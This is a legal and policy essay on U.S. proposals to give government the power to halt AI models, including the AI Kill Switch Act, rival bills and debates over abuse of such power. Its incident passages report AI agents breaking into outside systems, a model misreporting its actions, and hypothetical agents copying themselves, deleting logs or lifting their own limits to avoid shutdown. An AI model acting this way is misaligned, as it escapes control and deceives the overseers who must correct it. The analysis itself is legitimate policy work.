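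| Pentagon Papers (Stewart) | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Close to certain |

The chemical cases fit a hosted AI model better than the speech cases do. The provider sells a continuing service, and a regulator can restrict part of it, watch the results and change the restriction later, as the EPA did with lead. An order to block working exploits targets what the answers let people do. The comparison fails if officials object to a model's opinions. If the government halted a chatbot because it criticised the President, a judge should treat that as censorship even if the developer's speech rights were uncertain, because users also have a right to receive information.

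Publishing weights looks more like publishing Morland's article, since it happens once and nobody can reverse it. But an article has an effect only by persuading or informing readers, while weights take effect when a computer runs them. The Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning fits weights poorly, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. Researchers do exchange, study and modify weights, so a court could find some expression in publishing them. The DVD case is probably the closest match. Under that standard, the government would have to show a real danger but would not have to meet Stewart's test.

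Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which makes a mistaken release worse, so the expected-loss rule requires less proof before a halt. But a developer who publishes weights has a better free-speech claim than one who sells access, so constitutional law may require more.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censors to hold a film back only for a short, fixed period before a judge ruled, and made them prove that they could lawfully ban it. A similar rule for model weights could reduce the conflict by letting the government delay a release on early evidence but requiring it to justify a longer ban in court. The delay would achieve little if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime, much as the *Press Connection* published the bomb design.

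## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival American proposals

Congress has not yet passed a statute for halting AI models. The most detailed bill so far is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors also had the Fable 5 order in mind. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as having to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down.

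### Which companies the bill covers

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also run the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Only a few companies are likely to meet all these tests. A developer that publishes a model's weights without hosting the model seems to fall outside the bill, and could not recall the copies anyway.

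Read literally, the revenue test leaves out every new model, because a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. A court might count revenue from the company's earlier models, but the drafters could remove the doubt by counting all of the company's AI revenue.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover models with national security uses, and any other factor the Secretary thought relevant.

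### A duty to keep an off switch

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

This duty would change little for an ordinary hosted chatbot, since Anthropic took Fable 5 down within hours without any such law. It would matter more for models that run on customers' own systems. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude on military systems, and the bill has no exception for such copies. The bill could therefore require a developer to build the same remote control that the Pentagon first gave as its reason for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

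### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds of covered incident, and each counts only if it happens outside structured testing.

| Covered incident | Example | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down | An agent copies itself to another server when staff try to stop it | No |
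| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | An agent managing a power grid causes a long blackout | Yes, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes the log of what it did | No |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | A purchasing agent removes its own spending limit | No |

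Three of these triggers have no minimum severity. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported what it had done and carried out tasks without permission. If OpenAI had released the model, that behaviour might well have counted as concealment or loss of control, and other models on the market probably behave similarly now and then. The main limit on the Secretary is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. A deleted log might justify a demand for better monitoring, but it would hardly justify a shutdown.

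The bill is too narrow in another respect, because it allows emergency orders only after an incident has happened. It mentions evidence of a "credible risk" only in the clause on milder tools. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problems behind the Fable 5 order, including models with "insufficient guardrails". But in June nobody had died or lost $100 million, and the complaint about Fable 5 was that people could misuse it, not that it had escaped anyone's control. A government lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but that reading would count every successful jailbreak as a loss of control.

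The bill also doesn't specify a standard of proof or a standard of review. The court would probably apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, and Anthropic could not have invoked even that against the export order.

### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered. The bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, set an expiry date for the order, or state what the company must do to have it lifted.

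The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

The first stage is much faster than California's hearing for robotaxi companies, which can take about eight weeks, but the same Secretary decides it. The court has no deadline. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. A company could therefore win its case after its model had lost most of its value.

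Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not make the largest developers comply. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to enforce the order. The bill guarantees a company notice and a chance for a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown.

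### Testing the bill on Hugging Face

The bill probably would not have applied to the breach that led to it. OpenAI said the incident occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI also had not yet released one of the two models, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale but had earned no revenue the year before.

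OpenAI's agents may not have pursued an unintended goal either. The company had asked them to hack, and they hacked somewhere it had not intended. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it."

Lieu could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would argue that the evaluation was still running. The Turkish news agency Anadolu also concluded that the breach might not have triggered the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) listed the issue among the bill's open questions four months after its introduction.

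The exemption has a good purpose, because developers would have a reason to test less if a model's misbehaviour in a test could lead to a shutdown. A narrower exemption could apply only to behaviour inside the test environment, so that the Act still covered anything a system did after leaving it. This would matter for developers other than OpenAI. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies.

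Even an amended bill would not have stopped the intrusion sooner, because nobody knew at the time whose agents were responsible. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the New York Republican Mike Lawler and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, addresses that problem more directly. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tracking AI agents and verifying who built and runs them.

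### Critics and supporters

Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and the Hugging Face timeline supports his view. He expects officials to misuse the power instead. The Reason article mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". Its backers abandoned it partly because people feared for free speech and thought central control would create a single point of failure.

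The bill's triggers concern what a system does, not the opinions it expresses, so on its face it does not invite censorship. Thierer's worry has more force with one clause, under which the Secretary's order after a covered incident may include suspending accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Terms of service are long and forbid many harmless things, so an official could try to use a real incident to cut off an unrelated critic. Such an order would be disproportionate, but the bill gives the company, and not the critic, a right of appeal. Deleting the words about terms of service would remove most of the danger.

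Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires. He compares the bill to American drone rules, which required years of approvals while China came to dominate the market. The comparison is weak because H.R. 9917 requires no approval before release. He is right that American law does not govern Chinese models, so a customer who fears a sudden shutdown may prefer a model that the US government cannot shut down.

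The Washington Examiner essay *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by lawyers who also describe themselves as technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would not stop a rogue AI that had changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. It argues that the switch would also create new risks for critical infrastructure, because hospitals and banks that depend on a model could fail along with it and hackers would have an obvious target. The essay recommends that regulators concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience instead. The bill tells the Secretary to consider such disruption when writing the general rules, but not when issuing an emergency order.

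Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from similar scenarios. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. If models may resist, a law should make sure the switch works. H.R. 9917 only partly does this, because it requires companies to have a switch but not to test it regularly. Its inspections come after an order, when a faulty switch would already have failed.

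Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the requirement to help business, since customers in high-stakes markets will trust systems that someone can stop. The sponsors' best reply to Thierer is that the government already halts models under vague authority. But H.R. 9917 would leave the export statute in place, so a future Commerce Secretary who found the new triggers too narrow could send another letter like Lutnick's.

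Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather require monitoring. He said there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The July breach partly supports him. The agents got into another company's computers on their own, but OpenAI had trouble finding them, not stopping them.

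### A switch in the company's hands

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to install a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Kennedy's version gives officials no new power to abuse, but it does nothing about a company that waits too long to use its kill switch because others would bear much of the damage.

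Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The computing and revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917 largely avoid this objection. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

### Anthropic's proposal

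On 10 June, Anthropic called for a government power to block models, two days before the Commerce Department's order against the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft, testing them and blocking or reversing the release of those that fail. Eight days before Anthropic's call, OpenAI had published a plan whose evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

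Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework with the essay. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the spending test, a company could be covered before it had sold anything. An independent evaluator would assess the risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

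A government agency would review the results. It could act if the developer had skipped the required tests or reports, if the evaluator was biased or unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could seek fines, forbid further model releases until the developer corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

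Anthropic lists several protections against abuse, which legislators could combine as they liked:

- The agency would have to sue to obtain any remedy. In an imminent emergency it might act provisionally, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, only on one of the listed violations.
- The agency would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and a developer could challenge its decisions in an expedited court process.

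These rules address the abuses Anthropic alleged in its own disputes. Under them, Emil Michael could not have negotiated a contract with Anthropic and then written the risk assessment against the company. Under the equal-treatment rule, officials would have had to answer Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with rival models as a legal argument.

The most doubtful rule bars the agency from acting on its own assessment. Suppose Amazon's researchers had found a catastrophic flaw a week after the evaluator approved the model. The agency would have had to wait until the evaluator or the developer changed its assessment, even if the agency's own experts had confirmed the flaw. A better rule would let the agency act on its own tests for a few days and then require an outside evaluator or a judge to agree.

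Developers would also choose their own evaluators and might pick lenient ones. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators, assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases and paying them from a common fund. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to entrench its position. The thresholds would exempt small competitors, which weakens that accusation, but Anthropic already runs many of these tests and would find it easier to comply than a large newcomer would.

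### Notice, time to fix and a comparison with other models

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado drew more cautious lessons from the Fable 5 order. Her *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* calls for written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines and an appeal. Officials would tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a set period to repair its safeguards, as security researchers already do with software flaws. They would escalate only if the repair failed, first by restricting the dangerous behaviour or who could use the model. She notes that the government accepted a limit on users when it let about 100 vetted institutions return to Mythos 5.

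Her exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm is essential because a repair period also gives attackers time. She proposes a standard severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one for software vulnerabilities. It would help officials decide when the exception applies.

She would also require officials to show, before restricting a closed American model, that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same capability. That would put the burden of proof on the government and prevent halts that achieve nothing, but it would also let the slowest regulator set the standard for everyone. Once a Chinese developer released an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, officials could not make any American company remove it, even from a model that was easier to use and had far more customers. Officials should instead have to show that a halt would prevent substantial harm, which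 is a lower bar than showing that the capability is unique.

### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The main rival to H.R. 9917 in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers to publish documentation on their models, manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents, and their duties would depend on their size. Neither Broadband Breakfast's account nor the article on Lieu's website mentions any power to halt a model.

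The bill could still affect who halts models, because as introduced it would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would need evidence from those sources to stop dangerous releases. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal one does.

Existing state laws do not appear to let regulators halt AI systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a deployment or demand particular safeguards. Amodei describes both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation. The Illinois law goes furthest because it will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).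 An auditor may find a danger, but the law would mainly make it known.

California came closer with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Critics said the shutdown requirement would discourage open-source development, because nobody can switch off a published model. Just Security's essay proposes avoiding this problem by letting officials pause a model before its release, but only over severe harms. It considers SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage reasonable. That threshold is higher than the one in H.R. 9917, but under the essay's proposal officials could act before anyone had died.

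### How much Congress must specify

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may let an agency fill in the details if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set that test in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) and has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it unanimously upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", adding that broader powers need more guidance. H.R. 9917 lists its triggers and requires proportionate measures, so it would almost certainly pass the test.

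If the bill's wording is vague, the government is more likely to lose power through a court's narrow reading than through a constitutional challenge. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. A judge could narrow the bill's undefined phrase "high-stakes context", much as Justice Stevens narrowed OSHA's statute in the benzene case. Congress therefore has good reason to be more specific than the Constitution requires, especially about whether the government can act on a risk alone or must wait for an incident.

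### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Ten more members had signed on by early October, all Democrats except Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it hasn't passed by then, its sponsors must introduce it again.

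Paul's objection on 16 September stopped Kennedy's attempt to pass the AI Emergency Button Act without a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley has his own safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the three proposals to advance. The text of Trahan's revision to the FRONTIER Act is still pending, and Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. Anthropic's framework and Maldonado's recommendations remain proposals.

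California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

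## Is possible abuse a reason to withhold the power?

If Adam Thierer is right that officials would misuse a kill switch, Congress should not pass a kill-switch law, even one with better triggers and faster appeals. Americans have argued about this kind of objection since 1787, when they were deciding how much power a national government should have. One side holds that officials will sooner or later abuse any power that can be abused, so legislators should not create it. The other side answers that every useful power can be abused, and that legislators should consider how likely abuse is and what the public would lose without the power.

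### From Brutus to the choke point

Brutus was the pen name of an opponent of the US Constitution, probably the New York judge Robert Yates. In *Brutus No. 1* (1787) he wrote that people with power "are ever disposed to increase it". He argued that high office attracts ambitious people, and that in so large a country the public would know little of what they did and would struggle to remove them. In his fourth essay, quoted by the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, he adds that rulers with discretion "almost always" use it to oppress. His point about public knowledge applies well to AI. The Commerce Department gave no reasons for its June order, and the White House showed its testing framework to only a handful of companies, so voters could hardly judge either.

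People who distrust a new power often quote Chief Justice John Marshall's remark that "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". It comes from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on the national bank. Still, Marshall thought people could safely give their own legislature an unlimited power to tax them, because its members depended on their votes. He rejected Maryland's tax because the bank served the whole country, and people outside Maryland had no such check on the state's legislators.

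A halting power can fail the same test. A rule that stops every model with a given ability affects many companies and their customers, including some that officials don't want to anger. An order against one company gives everyone else little reason to complain, and the June order formally restricted only foreign nationals, who cannot vote. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments be able to stop several companies at once, with five-minute practice shutdowns every six months. It doesn't discuss abuse. Such a switch would be poorly suited to punishing a single critic, but an official who misused it would do far more damage than one who misused an order against one company.

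Loesel (2026) applied the argument to AI in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written in May for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The New York Times had just reported that the White House was considering a review of models before release. Loesel warned that such a review "will inevitably become a tool of political power" under some later administration. A company would earn nothing from a new model until officials approved it, so officials could demand a lot in return for approval. They might start by requiring safeguards against cyber weapons and later demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy.

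Loesel's evidence is China, which made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security reviews to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. The example is weaker than it looks, because the 2023 rules required providers to uphold "core socialist values" from the start, so the censorship did not grow out of safety testing. American regulators have approved aircraft for decades, and their best-known recent failure was approving the Boeing 737 MAX too easily. But officials have a stronger motive to interfere with chatbots than with aircraft, because chatbots answer questions about politics.

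Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI instead. A few weeks later, the White House got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 just by asking, so a voluntary system can have a choke point too. The warning applies more strongly to approval before release than to halting, because an official who approves models can bargain over every release, while the holder of a halting power must at least claim that a trigger has occurred.

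### Madison, Story and Holmes

James Madison, for whom the institute is named, criticized this kind of argument in *Federalist No. 41* (1788). He complained that the Constitution's opponents dwelt on possible abuses without asking whether the new powers were necessary. Every power to do good, he wrote, involves discretion that officials can misapply. Legislators should therefore first decide whether the public needs a power and, if it does, guard against its misuse as well as they can.

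Justice Joseph Story made a similar point for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), after Virginia's highest court had denied that the justices could review its decisions. Story called it "always a doubtful course" to oppose a power because someone might abuse it. He reasoned that someone must have the final decision, and whoever has it can abuse it. If the government cannot halt a model, the final decision belongs to the developer, which can also misuse it.

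But Story was interpreting a constitution that, in his view, had already granted the power. A judge who adds limits to an existing grant is overruling the people who made it. Congress would be making the grant, so it can count the risk of abuse against a bill and write in any limits it chooses.

In 1928, the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on petrol sold to the federal government. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented and answered Marshall, writing, "The power to tax is not the power to destroy while this Court sits." The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Counterarguments in History* quotes the passage. Holmes wrote that lawyers of Marshall's day assumed that a state with any power had all of it, so they felt they had to deny it altogether. He thought that most legal distinctions are matters of degree, and that a court can let regulators set prices and still stop them from setting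 ruinous ones.

Holmes's argument depends on his last four words, because he was relying on judges who could step in when a government went too far. Congress has exempted export controls from most judicial review, so someone who accepts his reasoning could support a halting power with a proper appeal and still object to the one Lutnick used.

### Vermeule's optimal rate of abuse

Adrian Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, developed the second view into a theory in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), which treats constitutions as devices for managing political risks. He rejects what he calls precautionary constitutionalism. According to Harvard Law School's summary, its followers write rules as if officials who could abuse a power were certain to do so. Vermeule objects that a precaution against one risk can create another. He wants lawmakers to weigh all the risks together, including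 the risk of doing nothing.

The law professor Eric Posner gives an example in *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk*. In 2013 an appeals court ruled against several of President Obama's recess appointments, which a president makes without the Senate's consent while it is away. The judges seemed to fear that presidents would avoid the Senate altogether, and they ignored the risk that important posts would stay empty. In 2014 the Supreme Court also ruled against Obama, but on the narrower ground that the Senate had been away for only three days. Presidents kept the power for longer breaks, which is the kind of solution Holmes had in mind.

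Vermeule (2015) argues in *Optimal Abuse of Power* that the best achievable amount of abuse is above zero. One reason is that the inspectors and judges who prevent abuse cost money and can abuse their own positions, so someone has to watch them too. With a halting power, the main drawback of such safeguards would be delay, since each additional sign-off leaves a dangerous model running longer.

Vermeule also argues that private companies abuse power. James Landis, who helped design the regulatory agencies of the 1930s, compared large corporations to the Stuart kings of England. Vermeule concludes that a state too constrained to do wrong would also be too weak to restrain such companies. American law has long accepted some risk of official abuse in exchange for effective regulation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a state medical board both investigate a doctor and decide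 whether to suspend his licence, despite the obvious risk of bias.

His last reason is that legislatures act too slowly for a changing economy, so they hand power to officials and accept some abuse as a result. The Regulatory Review's *The Administrative State and the Optimal Abuse of Power* (2014), a short version of his theory, claims that the best institutions of 2014 would tolerate more abuse than those of 1789. By that logic, AI calls for even more tolerance because it changes faster than most industries. But rapid change also makes abuse more harmful, since a halted model loses value while a court decides.

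### Replies to Vermeule

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, reviewed Vermeule's book in *A Fox in the Hedges* (2015). He objects that the result depends on how heavily one weighs each risk, and that the neutral language of risk can hide the preferences of the person doing the weighing. Vermeule worries less than Turley about an ever stronger presidency. Turley argues that if a stronger presidency threatens the whole constitutional system, the precautionary rules may be best even on Vermeule's own terms. He adds that the separation of powers protects deliberation and liberty as well as preventing disasters, and that a list of risks omits those benefits.

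The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that lawmakers, officials and judges should each have a separate say before the state uses its power on anyone. Vermeule replies that all three have had their say when Congress passes a law giving an agency power, the president signs it and the courts can test its constitutionality. That reply is strong for a statute like H.R. 9917 but weaker when officials stretch an old statute, because nobody in Congress was thinking about chatbots when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

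Jon Elster, a social theorist, doubts that anyone can calculate the best compromise between values such as expertise and impartiality, but he grants that some reforms are clearly improvements. Vermeule says this is enough for his argument, because lawmakers can keep making clear improvements until none are left. For a halting power, requiring prompt written reasons would be a clear improvement because they take little effort to provide, but nobody could calculate whether a court should have to rule within ten days or fourteen.

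Vermeule's step-by-step method is harder to follow when a step is hard to undo. Congress can grant a president a new power with ordinary majorities and the president's signature. Taking it back from a president who wants to keep it requires two-thirds of both chambers, because the president can veto the repeal. Brutus's remark that people with power try to increase it is a good reason to write an expiry date into the statute, so that Congress must decide again after seeing how officials have behaved.

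Some opponents would reject the power even if nobody abused it. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2016), John Hasnas told Vermeule that efficient government was the last thing he wanted where restraining liberty was concerned, and admitted that he objected to laws restraining liberty whoever made them. Opponents of a kill switch should say whether they would accept one if its holder were perfectly fair. If they would not, better safeguards will never satisfy them, and the disagreement is over whether anyone should stop companies from selling what they have built.

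### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that each decade there is a 10% chance of an AI emergency in which a halting power would avert $50 billion of harm, and a 50% chance that officials abuse the power at a cost of $12 billion. The expected benefit per decade is $5 billion and the expected cost is $6 billion, so legislators should withhold the power.

Suppose Congress adds published triggers, written reasons and a fast appeal. These safeguards cut the chance of abuse to 20%, but they slow officials down, so the power averts only $45 billion in an emergency. The expected gain is now $2.1 billion. A stricter law requiring a full trial before any halt might cut the chance of abuse to 5% but avert only $20 billion, because most of the damage would come before the verdict.

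| Version of the power | Chance of abuse per decade | Expected benefit | Expected cost of abuse | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50% | $5.0 billion | $6.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Reasons and a fast appeal | 20% | $4.5 billion | $2.4 billion | +$2.1 billion |
| Trial before any halt | 5% | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion | +$1.4 billion |

Requiring a trial nearly eliminates abuse but leaves the public $0.7 billion worse off than the lighter safeguards do. This is what Vermeule means by an optimal rate of abuse. Legislators should keep adding safeguards as long as each one prevents more harm from abuse than it causes by slowing responses, and some abuse will usually remain.

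Someone who treats abuse as certain would count the full $12 billion every time and reject all three versions, whatever the safeguards. But someone could instead treat the emergency as certain, and would then accept even the version without safeguards. Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* (2014) gives an example of this second attitude, the Bush administration's doctrine that even a tiny risk of terrorism justified countermeasures. Planning for the worst case can therefore support either granting or withholding the power, depending on which worst case one plans for.

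### Where the arithmetic is weak

The least reliable figure in the example is the cost of abuse. A halted company can estimate its own losses, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case, but nobody can put a price on how other developers respond, such as by keeping quiet about government policy or training their models to flatter the president. One abuse could also weaken the power, because companies and customers who remember it may resist the next order even if the danger is real. Philip Wallach argued in Cato Unbound's *Our Simmering Crisis* (2016) that Vermeule was too relaxed about public confidence in government by agencies, so he would probably include that loss in the total. If orders must come with reasons and a fast appeal, the power stops being worthwhile once an abuse costs more than $22.5 billion.

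Very unlikely disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the power helps a president to silence opponents permanently, and that this harm is valued at $500 billion. That adds $5 billion to the expected cost and turns the gain of $2.1 billion into a loss of $2.9 billion. Adding a 0.1% chance that the power prevents a catastrophe costing $10 trillion turns that loss into a gain of $7.1 billion. Nobody has good evidence for either probability, so Turley and someone worried about human extinction could agree on all the ordinary costs and benefits and still reach opposite conclusions.

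The power also passes to later administrations for as long as the statute stays in force. Suppose a careful administration has a 5% chance of abusing the power in a four-year term, a vindictive one has a 60% chance, and one term in four is vindictive. The average chance of abuse is about 19% per term, or about 40% per decade. Even if the holder had to give reasons and orders could be appealed quickly, the power would then produce a net loss of about $0.4 billion, although three in four administrations were careful. Loesel is therefore right to ask what a later administration would do with the power, though "inevitably" overstates the risk. Legislators should do this calculation for an average president, whether or not they trust the current one.

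The example also assumes that officials without a halting power would do nothing in an emergency. Vermeule has suggested that legislative gridlock could create demand for action outside the constitution, though he thought it a remote possibility. In a much milder case, the June export order, officials who had no statute for halting a model used an export statute. Suppose that improvising in this way carries a 30% chance of abuse per decade and averts $30 billion of harm in an emergency. Withholding the new power would then cost $0.6 billion instead of nothing, and granting the version with reasons and a fast appeal would be $2.7 billion better than withholding it.

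That comparison works only if the new statute replaces the old ones, because an official with a bad motive will choose whichever law has the fewest checks. If Congress left the export statute available and the chance of abuse stayed at 30%, the new power's balance would fall from $2.1 billion to $0.9 billion. H.R. 9917 would leave the older statutes available. Adding a clause that makes it the only way to halt a model for safety reasons would probably prevent more abuse than another layer of appeal.

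### What the 2026 record can support

Depending on the definition, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the June export order could both count as abuse, or only one, or neither. Under the definitions Vermeule accepts, officials commit abuse when they flagrantly exceed their legal authority, or when they cause losses through selfishness, biased beliefs or too little information. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation. Nobody has established a bad motive for the export order, though it would meet the last definition if officials acted on too little evidence.

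If Lin was right, abuse is probably not rare under the present officials and statutes, because it happened in the first year that federal officials used their powers against a frontier model's developer. A 20% chance of abuse per decade implies about a 2% chance in any one year, and a 95% chance per decade implies about 26%. An abuse in the first year is therefore about twelve times as likely at the higher rate. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence for frequent abuse, because what happened in 2026 is part of why people are now debating the risk.

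Two episodes are too few, however, to reliably estimate how often the power would be abused. Even if exactly one was an abuse and the two were independent, the abuse rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99% by standard statistical methods. They were not independent, since the same administration took both actions against the same company within about three months. They also cannot show how another president would behave, or how this one would treat a favored developer.

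The count also omits cases that nobody contested. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, so no judge examined the officials' reasons. A company that drops a safety limit or a public criticism after a phone call may leave no record, which would make abuse look rarer than it is. Routine uses of these powers attract little attention, which has the opposite effect. California, for example, has halted driverless cars under published rules, and no court has found that it did so to punish a critic.

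The two episodes also provide little evidence of how well safeguards work. Lin blocked the Pentagon's first designation 23 days after Hegseth signed it, which suggests that a quick court can limit the damage from abuse even when it does not deter it. In the example, halving the cost of an abuse from $12 billion to $6 billion would help as much as halving its probability. But no judge ruled on the export order. No federal official has halted a frontier model under a law written for that purpose, so nobody knows whether such a law would bring the chance of abuse near 20%.

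## Who should hold the power

How often the power to halt AI systems leads to abuse depends largely on who holds it. A good holder would understand AI systems, act quickly, resist political pressure, gain nothing from the developer's success and be accountable for its mistakes. No existing institution does well on all five criteria, as these rough ratings show.

| Holder | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence from politics | Independence from the developer | Accountability |
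|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Hours | Partial | None | To its owners, and to courts after harm |
| President or cabinet secretary | Low, but can call on experts | Hours | None | Usually high | To voters |
| Specialist agency | Medium to high | Days | Low | Medium | To the President, Congress and courts |
| Independent commission | Medium to high | Weeks | High until 2026 | Medium | Weak |
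| Court | Low | Hours to months | High | High | Written reasons and appeals |
| Outside auditors | High | Days to weeks | Fairly high | Low if the developer pays | Loss of contract or licence |

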